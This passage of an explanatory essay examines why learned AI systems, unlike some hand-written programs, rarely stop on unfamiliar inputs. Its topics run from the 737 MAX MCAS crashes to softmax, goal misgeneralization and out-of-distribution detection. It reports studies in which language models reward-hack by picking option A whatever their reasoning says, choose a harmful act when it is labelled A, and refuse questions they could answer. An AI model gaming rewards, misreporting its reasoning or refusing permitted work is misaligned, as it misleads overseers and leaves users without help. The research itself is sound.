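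Mycin's advice went to a doctor, who could ignore it, but the Boeing 737 MAX had a hand-written software function that acted directly on the aircraft. The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A very high angle can make the wing stall, which means it loses lift.

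The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the captain's sensor read more than 20 degrees higher than the copilot's, as Fortune (2018) reported. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes what such a reading set off:

1. MCAS responded to the false angle by moving the stabiliser to push the nose down.
2. The pilots used an electric switch to move the stabiliser back.
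3. When they released the switch, MCAS reset. Five seconds later it pushed the nose down again, because the sensor still gave a high reading.
4. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. Repeated commands could therefore push it so far that the pilots could no longer compensate with the elevators, the movable surfaces they use to raise and lower the nose.

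The crash killed all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor failure, and Aerospace Manufacturing and Design gives the combined toll as 346. MCAS was one of several causes. Indonesia's investigators blamed mechanical problems, design problems and a lack of proper pilot training, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). A repair shop had also wrongly calibrated the Lion Air plane's sensor, which was a replacement.

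This could happen without the MCAS software malfunctioning. The software applied its rule to the number it received and did not compare that number with the other sensor's reading. The plane was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the FAA found that the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. Ariane 5's guidance units and MCAS both followed their specifications, but the guidance units shut down over an overflow that was probably harmless, while MCAS kept acting on a serious error.

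David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, calls machines that behave this way *literal-minded*, because they cannot detect whether their model of the world matches the world they are in (*Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, 2015). Their actions would be right if the model were accurate. Pushing the nose down, for example, would have been the correct response if the angle of attack really had been dangerously high.

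Woods takes the idea of literal-minded machines from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned about them in 1950. Woods writes that people are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome, whereas artificial agents are cut off from the world. People therefore have to notice and correct any mismatch between the machine's behaviour and the situation. Woods observes that when they fail, others ask why they didn't stop the automation. The developers may reply that the system performed as designed, while the operators had been wondering what it was doing and how to stop it. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

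Woods's slides draw on decades of accidents and field studies, so they show that the pattern recurs but not how often. The slides also weaken the contrast in the first premise, because Wiener was writing long before learned systems were common. Woods (2025) repeats the warning for AI agents and adds that misbehaviour has larger consequences when the agents are more capable.

### Programs built to continue past errors

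If hand-written programs halted by nature, it would take a rewrite to stop them from doing so. Rinard and colleagues did it by changing the compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program. They took five widely used programs: the web server Apache, the mail server Sendmail, the mail readers Pine and Mutt, and a file manager called Midnight Commander. Each contained a known memory error. The team built three versions of each:

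- **Standard.** An ordinary C compiler added no memory checks.
- **Bounds-checked.** A stricter compiler added checks that ended the program at the first invalid use of memory.
- **Failure-oblivious.** The team's own compiler added checks too, but the program continued when one failed. It discarded any value that it was about to write outside the proper bounds and made up a value for any invalid read.

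The made-up values had to be chosen with some care. On certain inputs, Midnight Commander searches for a slash past the end of a block of memory, and the search never ends if it doesn't find one. The compiler therefore supplied a sequence that runs through all the small whole numbers, with zeros and ones appearing more often than the rest. Computers store characters as numbers, so the sequence eventually produces a slash.

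The failure-oblivious version of Pine, an email program, let users keep reading their mail despite a memory error. A message with many special characters in its "From" line made Pine write past the end of its allotted memory. The standard version crashed and the bounds-checked version halted, both during startup, so users could not read any mail until they removed the message by some other means. The failure-oblivious version just cut the sender's details short in the message list, which shows only the beginning of a long "From" line anyway. The full line appeared when the user opened the message.

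Sendmail made a memory error every time it woke up to check for mail, so its bounds-checked version could not run at all. Apache replaces any worker process that halts, which kept all three versions in service. But when the team flooded the server with requests that triggered the error, the failure-oblivious version handled about 5.7 times as many ordinary requests as the bounds-checked one, which lost time restarting processes. The failure-oblivious version was also more secure than the standard one, because it discards the harmful data that attacks exploiting such memory errors write out of bounds.

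Restarting Pine would not have helped, because the same message would have stopped it again. Chandra found that most of the faults in bug reports for Apache, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database were Bohrbugs, which recur every time. This contradicts Gray's conjecture about mature programs.

The programs recovered partly because they handle one short request after another, so an error in one request rarely affects the next. Sometimes continuing also turned an unforeseen error into one the programmers had prepared for. For example, when Mutt converts a folder name to another text format, it sets aside memory for twice the original length, but some names grow to 7/3 of their length. The failure-oblivious version cut such a name short and requested a folder that didn't exist from the mail server. The server returned an error, which Mutt had code to handle.

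Rinard and colleagues acknowledge that the program may take a path no programmer anticipated and produce unacceptable results. They expect the method to suit many numerical programs poorly, since one wrong value can affect most of a calculation. They also worry that developers who rely on the mechanism will fix fewer bugs, and suggest banning it during development. They tested the method on five programs chosen for their known errors, and judged for themselves whether the results were acceptable. Scientists computing a result, or clerks relying on a payroll program, might well prefer a crash to a made-up number.

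All three versions came from nearly the same source code, which matters more for the first premise than which version was best. The person who chose the compiler determined whether these programs halted.

### Halting and limited reach

The premise holds in a weaker form. A narrow program may halt often, but it does so because of its checks and traps, not because it is narrow. Narrowness may make checks easier to write, because a limited task has fewer conditions to consider.

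Most narrow programs are also limited in what they can do, and this protection is easy to mistake for halting. The skin-disease program could only display the word "measles", and anyone standing next to the car would have ignored it. This protection works even for errors that nobody foresaw, because the program doesn't have to detect them.

Boeing's repairs to MCAS used both kinds of protection. Some changes make the system stop. The software now takes readings from both sensors and, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, does not use them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A separate monitor can detect and shut down erroneous stabiliser commands from the flight computers. Other changes limit what MCAS can do even if it acts on a false reading. It can act only once each time the sensors register a high angle, and it must stop moving the stabiliser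 while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the plane.

The original MCAS controlled one surface for one purpose, and that was enough to bring down two aircraft, so a narrow task does not guarantee a narrow range of harm. Still, a program with one kind of output can usually cause fewer kinds of damage than a system that can send messages, move money and delete files. People probably remember some narrow machines as stopping safely when their limited outputs were what prevented damage. A broader system can lose that protection even if it halts as often as the program it replaces.

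Hand-written programs do have one clear advantage when it comes to halting, because they work with quantities that have a known meaning, such as an angle in degrees. Once investigators had traced the MCAS commands to a single bad sensor, engineers knew which two numbers ought to agree and could write a rule for what to do when they didn't.

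## Why learned systems produce an answer for every input

An image classifier receives a grid of brightness values, and no single value shows whether the picture contains an animal. Its builders therefore have nothing obvious to check, and the usual design has no step at which the classifier could stop without giving an answer.

### Partial and total functions

A function is *total* if it has an output for every possible input, and *partial* if some inputs have no output. Division is a partial function on pairs of numbers, because 5 ÷ 0 has no value. The XML parser computes a partial function on text files, because it returns a structured document only for well-formed files. The ten-animal classifier computes a total function on images.

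Programmers can make any partial function total by adding an output that means "error". The parser's error report is such an output. In practice, the important questions are whether a system's possible outputs include a refusal and what triggers it. The classifier's ten possible outputs are all animals, so none of them is a refusal.

The second premise, that learned systems return an output for any input, is also not quite true. A classifier accepts only a grid of numbers of a certain shape, and the code around it usually raises an error if it receives anything else. But this code checks only the format, so a photograph of a tractor still passes.

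Most classifiers end with a formula called *softmax*, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. If the scores for the ten animals are z₁ to z₁₀, the probability of animal i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀)).

Every term is positive and the ten results add up to 1, so softmax divides all the probability among the ten animals and leaves none for "something else". Suppose the tractor scores 0.5 for elephant and 0 for each of the other nine animals. Elephant gets 15.5%, the others get 9.4% each, and the program outputs "elephant". Only the differences between the scores matter, so the probabilities would be the same if elephant scored −49.5 and the rest −50, perhaps because the picture looked like none of them. A program could treat 15.5% as a warning, but this helps only if the top probability drops on unfamiliar pictures.

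A language model makes the same kind of choice at each step of writing. It uses softmax to give every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities also add up to 1, so there is always a next token, even if the prompt is gibberish.

The vocabulary does contain a kind of stop. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), a mathematical account of how these models work, lists an "end of text" symbol alongside letters, spaces and punctuation. The model produces this symbol the same way as any other token. If the model never produces the symbol, the output is what *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) calls a non-terminating sequence, and the surrounding program has to cut the text off.

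The end symbol marks a text as complete, not as unreliable. Models learn even this simpler use from their training texts, and can learn it badly. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) reviews several such cases. Some translation models stop too early because they give short outputs too much probability. Some models that describe images, after training on long captions, keep writing when they have nothing left to describe. In an experiment with artificial strings of nested brackets, a model trained without the end symbol could handle strings up to ten times longer than those in its training data. The suggested reason is that models trained with the symbol learn to track length and stay within the lengths they have seen.

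A chatbot's "I don't know" is also a string of ordinary tokens, which the model produces if training has made them likely in that context.

### What the data leave open

Adding a refusal to the list of outputs would not determine when to use it. Suppose a machine has a sensor, and people have labelled its readings of 1, 2 and 3 as safe and 7, 8 and 9 as unsafe. A system trained on these examples may learn only a threshold above which it classifies every reading as unsafe. Any threshold between 3 and 7 fits all six examples.

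At x = 5, a cut at 4 gives "unsafe" and a cut at 6 gives "safe", though both cuts fit the data. The readings between 3 and 7 are the *region of disagreement*, where rules that fit the data equally well give different answers. A cautious learner keeps all the rules that fit and abstains wherever they disagree, while an ordinary learner picks one cut, perhaps the midpoint, and gives an answer for every reading.

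*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses the cautious learner in general form. This learner answers only when all the rules that fit the data agree. If the true rule is one of those it was allowed to consider, its answers are always correct, because the true rule fits the data and is therefore among the rules that agree. Ordinary learning is the special case in which the learner must answer every input.

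A reading of 100 is far outside the training data, but the cautious learner still answers "unsafe" because every cut between 3 and 7 gives that result. Suppose the unsafe readings may also form a bounded interval, as they would if the machine shook dangerously only at certain speeds. An interval from 5 to 50 fits the six examples, and so does one from 5 to 200. Only the second contains 100, so the cautious learner abstains.

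| New reading | Only thresholds allowed | Bounded intervals allowed too | Any rule allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Abstain |
| 5 | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| 100 | Unsafe | Abstain | Abstain |

The last column is the extreme case, where a rule may be any list of safe and unsafe readings. For each reading missing from the data, under some rules that fit the data it is safe, and under others it is unsafe. The cautious learner can therefore answer only for the six readings it has seen, which makes it a lookup table. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that even with a much smaller set of rules, straight-line boundaries between two classes, a learner that must never err has to reject everything in the worst case.

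So a learner generalizes by answering where the data alone do not decide, which requires an assumption about which rules are possible. The cautious learner needs such an assumption as much as the ordinary learner does. Its answer at 100 is only as reliable as the assumption that danger has a single threshold, and if the sensor has come loose, a reading of 100 may have nothing to do with danger. The example also shows that ambiguity is different from distance from the known examples. A reading of 5 lies between known examples and is ambiguous, while a reading of 100 lies far from all of them and may or may not be ambiguous.

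Avoiding every mistake can require a learner to abstain very often. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) discusses learners that may abstain as often as they like but must never give a wrong answer. Suppose that each input consists of n yes-or-no features and that exactly one combination of them is positive. Until such a learner has seen the positive combination, any new one might be it, so in the worst case the learner must abstain on every new combination until it has seen 2ⁿ − 1 of them, which is 1,023 for ten features. A learner that guessed "negative" for every new combination would make one mistake. Which learner is better depends on how much harm that mistake would do.

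Nobody writes down the set of allowed rules for a neural network. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes two settings of a network's weights that both do well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to find some kinds of rule before others.

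Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this bias by rewarding an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then putting it in mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. "Go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" fit the training equally well. Excluding mazes where the gem lay behind the line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made colour the right choice, and it had no way to report that the goal was ambiguous. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but this was due to poor navigation, not the ambiguity.

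### Losing the skill or only the goal

The third premise is that broader generalization makes outputs more capable without making them right. Testing it requires distinguishing goal misgeneralization from a mere loss of skill.

Loss of skill often looks like a breakdown. In Langosco and colleagues' example from the game CoinRun, changing the image contrast corrupts the agent's input, and it no longer plays competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports both failures in a single agent, so they can be compared directly. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. It earns reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner program that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow this partner.

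When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles, kept losing reward, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Doing nothing would usually have earned about zero, so the stuck agent was safer than the competent one. The competent agent's input included its recent rewards, which indicated that something was wrong, but nothing in its training had encouraged it to use them as a warning.

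In CoinRun, the best-known case of goal misgeneralization, the agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level when the coin had been moved. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable to test what the agent had learned to pursue instead, since "run right" and "run to the end wall" would produce the same behaviour in ordinary levels. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

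The agent also had a *critic*, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the learning. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood at the wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change them. The critic and the component that chose actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the real goal, the coin. The researchers expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the real goal or that come up more often. In another of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. After training where keys were scarce, it was tested where they were plentiful, and it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, though half were useless.

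An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers estimated how often agents would have touched an invisible coin. The agents touched the real coin slightly more often than that, which could mean that it attracted them a little. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, found that its own standard agent did 3.63% better than a baseline, and suggests that the agent may simply have been good at not dying or getting stuck.

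The two failures also look different to an observer. In a simple grid world, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a path came from an agent pursuing some goal. An agent that had memorised one route and moved randomly when off that route scored 0.07. An agent that reliably headed for the goal's old location scored 0.9999, and so did one that reached the goal wherever it was. A monitor that looks for confused behaviour would therefore catch the first agent but could not tell the second from the third.

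These experiments support the third premise as a statement about what can happen, but they are weak evidence about how often it happens, because the researchers designed most of them to produce the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* says this about many of its own examples. The agent that followed the bad partner is an exception, since it came from another project that was not meant to demonstrate the failure. All of these agents also date from 2022 or earlier and were trained only on their games.

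### The same failure in language models

Language models are trained on text about coins, mazes and much else, so one might expect them to infer the intended goal more often. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) tested this with an equivalent of CoinRun. The study turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options and used reinforcement learning to train ten models from three families, rewarding correct answers. During training, the correct answer was always option A. As with the coin, the reward was right every time, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. The test used 135 new questions with the options in random order.

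Many of the models learned to choose A. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. The models still had much of their mathematical skill, since the reasoning they wrote before choosing often led to the right number. In one answer, the model explicitly rejected option A in its reasoning and then selected it.

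Estimates of how often correct reasoning came with a wrong choice depend heavily on the method. For the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the figure was 66% of answers when a second language model judged them. It was 19% under a simpler check of only whether the last number in the reasoning was correct. In either case, a program could compare the reasoning with the choice and stop when they conflict, whereas CoinRun offers no such reasoning to check.

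The preference for option A extended beyond mathematics. On 50 general-knowledge and science questions, the smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose A 77% of the time after this training, compared with 27% for versions trained with shuffled options. Asked to choose between a harmful act and honest work, the model chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B, so the choice depended on the letter rather than the content. This second test used a single prompt, and the first was also small.

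The larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems. That fits the hope that broad knowledge helps a model find the intended goal. But the Llama model with 8 billion parameters did not, so Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine susceptibility. The study does not show whether the leading models of 2026, which are far larger than any it tested, would follow a cue this crude. They might still follow a subtler one, because a cue only has to fit the training rewards as well as the real goal does.

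Further training with shuffled options fixed some models but not others. Two of the three runs of the smaller Qwen model still chose A about 84% of the time on the general questions. In CoinRun, a little variety in the coin's position largely prevented the problem, but the training included that variety from the start.

A related failure is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly across many unrelated topics. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats it as another form of unintended generalization. The cause differs in that the training examples for emergent misalignment may themselves be harmful, whereas Mishra and colleagues rewarded only correct answers.

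Developers who suspect that training leaves the goal ambiguous can look for situations that separate the possible goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates this search by training the agent on situations with high *regret*, the gap between the best reward available and the reward the agent gets. This favours levels where running right earns little and fetching the coin would earn a lot, and it reduced goal misgeneralization. Choosing the situations with the lowest reward would work less well, because some of them offer little reward to any agent and so teach the agent nothing. Both searches are limited to situations that the level generator can produce.

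### Graceful degradation as an advantage

The connectionists of the 1980s, who tried to explain the mind with neural networks, saw continued operation as an advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, one of the attractions of these networks was *graceful degradation*. If the input is noisy or some units are destroyed, a network's response becomes somewhat less accurate but remains appropriate, whereas a classical computer typically fails catastrophically. Connectionists also hoped to avoid the brittleness of exact rules, which Lenat and Feigenbaum were criticizing in expert systems at the same time.

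Graceful degradation is useful when an input differs only slightly from familiar ones, because the familiar answer is still right. A classifier that rejected every slightly blurred photograph of a dog would be useless, and a speech recogniser has to work even when the speaker coughs. Graceful degradation gives no such assurance when no familiar answer applies. If a classifier's only labels are animals, for example, none of them is even approximately right for a photograph of a tractor.

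In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a connectionist network to produce the past tense of English verbs. It learned 460 verbs and could also produce past tenses for many verbs it had not been trained on. A program that looked verbs up in a list would have returned nothing for those. During training, the network also gave "broked" as the past tense of "break", an error that came from the same tendency that let it handle new regular verbs. Critics later pointed out that it did badly on some new regular verbs too. It gave its bad answers in the same form as its good ones.

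Whether a system should degrade gracefully or halt therefore depends on how far the input is from the training data and how much harm a wrong answer would do. The argument about fail-stop behaviour is strongest for inputs that share the training data's format but little else, because the two designs differ most on them.

### Training a system to stop

A more practical objection is that developers can make "stop" one of the outputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) did so in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* and found that a network can then stop more often on unfamiliar inputs without having trained on any.

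They noticed that as images become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best single answer for someone who had to respond without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, it is just the share of each class in the training data, and the program still picks a class. The researchers therefore trained a different kind of network to predict the reward for each possible action. Naming the right class earned 1 point, naming a wrong one cost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, naming any fixed class without looking would earn on average

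0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points.

As the pictures grew noisier, the network's predicted reward for every class drifted towards −3.5, which is worse than the reward for abstaining, so it abstained more often. On familiar images it did about as well as a standard classifier. On unfamiliar ones it received considerably more reward than the standard classifier, which almost never abstained.

This counts against any claim that learned systems are unable to stop, but the designers had to add the option to abstain and set its reward. With these rewards, naming a class has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 80%. The drift is a tendency with exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network. Kang and colleagues do not know exactly which kinds of unfamiliar input produce it, and they tested single decisions, not long sequences of actions.

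Developers have tried the same with language models. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes models that learned to output a special marker for "I don't know". When the researchers put relevant facts in the prompt, the models used the marker very differently, as one would hope. But the marker's precision, roughly the share of its uses that were justified, rose by 3 points on one set of questions and fell by more than 23 on another.

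A learned stop can also generalize wrongly, like any other learned behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a harmless case in which the language model Gopher was given ten worked examples of asking for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" Always asking at least one question was consistent with all ten examples.

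*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite error, in which a system refuses a task it can do. The researchers first trained a small language model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered science questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The model played each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it only for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B. Playing Alice earned more reward, so the model came to play her every time and refused the questions labelled B.

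The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Barzdukas and colleagues built the model to fail in this way and do not present it as typical. But the result shows that rewarding a model on one kind of task can determine when it refuses on another, even though no one rewarded the refusal.

The sensor example shows why a trained stop has this weakness. Suppose people add the readings 4.5 and 5.5 to the data and mark both "stop". A learner can then learn to stop at readings around 5, but the new examples don't cover a reading of 100. An engineer could add one line of code to reject any reading above 9, because a sensor reading is a single number with a known range. For a photograph or a paragraph, someone would first have to find a number that rises as the input becomes less familiar.

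## How confident neural networks are on unfamiliar inputs

The network's own confidence is an obvious candidate for measuring how familiar an input is, since softmax already produces probabilities for every input. If confidence always fell on inputs unlike the training data, a program could stop whenever confidence was below some threshold. The first half of the fourth premise, that learned systems do not reliably detect when they are outside their competence, would then be false.

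### Confidence, calibration and novelty

A classifier's *confidence* is the highest probability it gives to any class. The classifier is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is relative to a set of inputs. The ten-animal classifier could be perfectly calibrated on photographs of those animals and still be 90% confident about photographs of tractors, which it always gets wrong.

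*Novelty detection*, or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, means deciding whether an input comes from the training distribution. This differs from measuring confidence. For example, a photograph of a cat next to a dog may be familiar, but a good classifier should still split its probability between the two labels.

The best response also depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *covariate shift*, which leaves the correct label among the known ones, from *semantic shift*, which brings in new classes. Under covariate shift, the input might be a pencil sketch of a dog, and the ideal response is still "dog". Under semantic shift, it might be a tractor, for which none of the available labels is correct.

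### Why confidence can grow without limit

The best-known theoretical result on this subject is discouraging. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common kind of network becomes almost certain of its answer if someone multiplies the input by a large enough number. In a *ReLU network*, each internal unit passes on its signal if the signal is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The proof has four steps:

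1. As long as the same units are on and the same units are off, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Each on–off pattern defines a region of possible inputs, and there are finitely many regions.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers moves along a straight line, so it eventually reaches a region that it never leaves.
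3. In that last region, each score changes at a constant rate. The score with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead of the others.
4. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes and, at distance d along such a line, their scores are 2d and d. The confidence is then

exp(2d) / (exp(2d) + exp(d)) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

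The network's confidence is 0.73 at d = 1 and 0.993 at d = 5. At d = 20 it is only about two parts in a billion below 1, although the network may have had no training data near that point.

Adjusting the output afterwards does not solve the problem. A common way to calibrate a network is to divide all its scores by a fixed number, called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the confidence still reaches 0.993, but at d = 50 instead of d = 5. Rejecting low-confidence answers would not help either, because these answers have high confidence.

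The theorem requires that no two classes have scores that grow at the same rate in every direction within a region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate this. The theorem covers almost every direction, but it does not establish how far out an input must be. The result also depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues proved that, far from the data, a radial basis function network, which scores inputs by their closeness to stored examples, gives every class almost the same probability.

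The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, but images can still produce the same overconfidence. The researchers scaled up random noise images and then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. Standard networks for four image collections were more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

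Language models fit the theorem's assumptions less closely. Their input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be multiplied by 1,000, and their attention layers are not linear within regions.

### Bayesian and certified remedies

One remedy is to stop treating the network's weights as exactly known. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a bell-shaped probability distribution over the weights of the last layer alone. In the two-class example, let s be the uncertainty about how fast the gap between the scores grows. Their approximation replaces the gap d with

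d / √(1 + πs²d²/8).

Far from the data, the uncertainty grows as fast as the gap, so the confidence levels off. With s = 1, the confidence is 0.70 at d = 1 and 0.82 at d = 5, and it never exceeds about 0.83. The predicted labels stay the same. The proof covers only two classes, although experiments with more classes also gave good results. The limit can be well above 50%, so a threshold set too low would still let inputs far from the data through.

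Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, offer a stronger guarantee. They add two simple density models to the classifier, one for the familiar images and one for a broad sample of other images. Far from the training data, the second model outweighs the first, and the classifier provably gives every class nearly the same probability. They can also certify low confidence for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. However, "far" refers to a mathematical distance between images, and a picture of a new kind of animal may not be far from the training data by that measure.

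In an earlier remedy for overconfidence, Hein and colleagues trained a network on noise as well as on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. This lowered the network's confidence on noise, including noise altered to make it as confident as possible. The table gives the average confidence on several kinds of image. An even spread over the ten classes would be 10%.

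| Images | Standard training | Training with altered noise |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs from CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other classes | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 11.2% |

The training worked well on noise and house numbers but made no difference on photographs of other things. Even the standard network was less confident on the unfamiliar collections than on its own test images, but the difference was too small to make detection easy. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

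### Reversion towards a constant guess

That fall in confidence is part of a wider pattern in which a network's outputs drift towards the best constant guess as its inputs become less familiar. Kang and colleagues used this drift to train a network to abstain. If the classes are equally common, the best constant guess gives every class the same probability, so drifting towards it lowers a classifier's confidence.

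They tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The unfamiliar inputs included images with noise or blur, drawings in place of photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by other customers. The models included convolutional networks, a standard design for images, and a transformer, the design behind modern language models. To measure how unfamiliar the inputs were, they trained a separate, simple classifier to tell new inputs from training inputs. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the main network's outputs generally were to the constant.

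The pattern also appeared outside classifiers, in networks that predicted a number together with a margin of error, such as a person's age from a photograph. When the faces were blurred, the predictions moved towards the average age and a wide margin. The predicted margin grew, which rules out the explanation that all outputs shrink on unfamiliar inputs.

Kang and colleagues argue that networks behave this way because training tunes each layer's weights to a small set of signal patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The final output therefore comes mostly from the *biases*, constants that the network adds whatever the input is. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant guess. The researchers also proved a version of this for a simplified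 class of ReLU networks.

There are exceptions. When the researchers altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved away from the constant and its internal signals became stronger. Speckled noise on faces had a similar effect on the age predictor, which gave higher ages as the noise increased. The researchers suspect that the predictor had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

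For the product reviews, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar examples that the network misclassified, which probably exaggerated the effect because classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong. Their main experiments also concern covariate shift, where one of the known labels is still correct. They support the idea that a classifier is less confident about a sketch of a dog, but they are weaker evidence about the tractor, which fits none of the known labels.

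Reversion makes a system cautious only if the designer arranges the training so that the best constant guess is also a safe action. Kang and colleagues did this for the network that learned to abstain. On four image collections, its rewards came fairly close to those of an ideal system that had access to the unfamiliar test data. By contrast, a network trained to predict a drug dose as a single number would drift towards the average dose on unfamiliar inputs, which could be dangerous for a child, and nothing in the output would indicate a problem.

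### How both results can hold

The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. In a two-class ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by five multiplies the gap between the two scores by five. If a familiar image produces a gap of 5, the network's confidence is 0.993. An unfamiliar image of the same overall brightness that matches the learned patterns only a fifth as well produces a gap of 1 and a confidence of 0.73. Kang and colleagues observed this kind of drop in confidence. Multiplying the unfamiliar image by five raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 0.993, which is consistent with the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

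The signal usually weakens as an input gets stranger, but it strengthens as the input's values get larger. Cameras limit how large pixel values can be, so reversion is probably the better guide to ordinary photographs. The theorem applies more directly to measurements with no upper limit. An engineer can add a range check for each of these measurements, but the checks would miss unusual combinations of normal values.

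Deliberately altered inputs don't fit this division, because they can strengthen the signal without leaving the permitted range. Both teams found that such inputs could prevent the usual fall in confidence. So a network may be less confident, on average, on ordinary unfamiliar inputs and still give no protection against someone trying to fool it.

### How detectors work

Most detectors give each input a score and reject the input if its score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, which is the network's confidence. Li and colleagues note that it remains highly competitive despite many newer proposals.

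Other methods use the network's *features*, the internal numbers from which it calculates the class scores. A detector can measure how far a new input's features are from those of the training examples. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of each class, which accounts for how widely features normally vary in each direction.

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. The networks should agree on familiar inputs, where the training data determine the answer, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. An ensemble resembles the cautious learner that abstains when the rules that fit its data disagree, except that the ensemble samples a few of those rules instead of considering all of them.

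*Outlier exposure* adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to give every class equal probability for those images. The noise training by Hein and colleagues is a variant that doesn't need real outliers.

Researchers usually compare detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct detections against the share of false alarms at every threshold. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define this area as the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.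 Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a machine needs one to decide when to stop. Many studies therefore also report the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

### Near and far novelty

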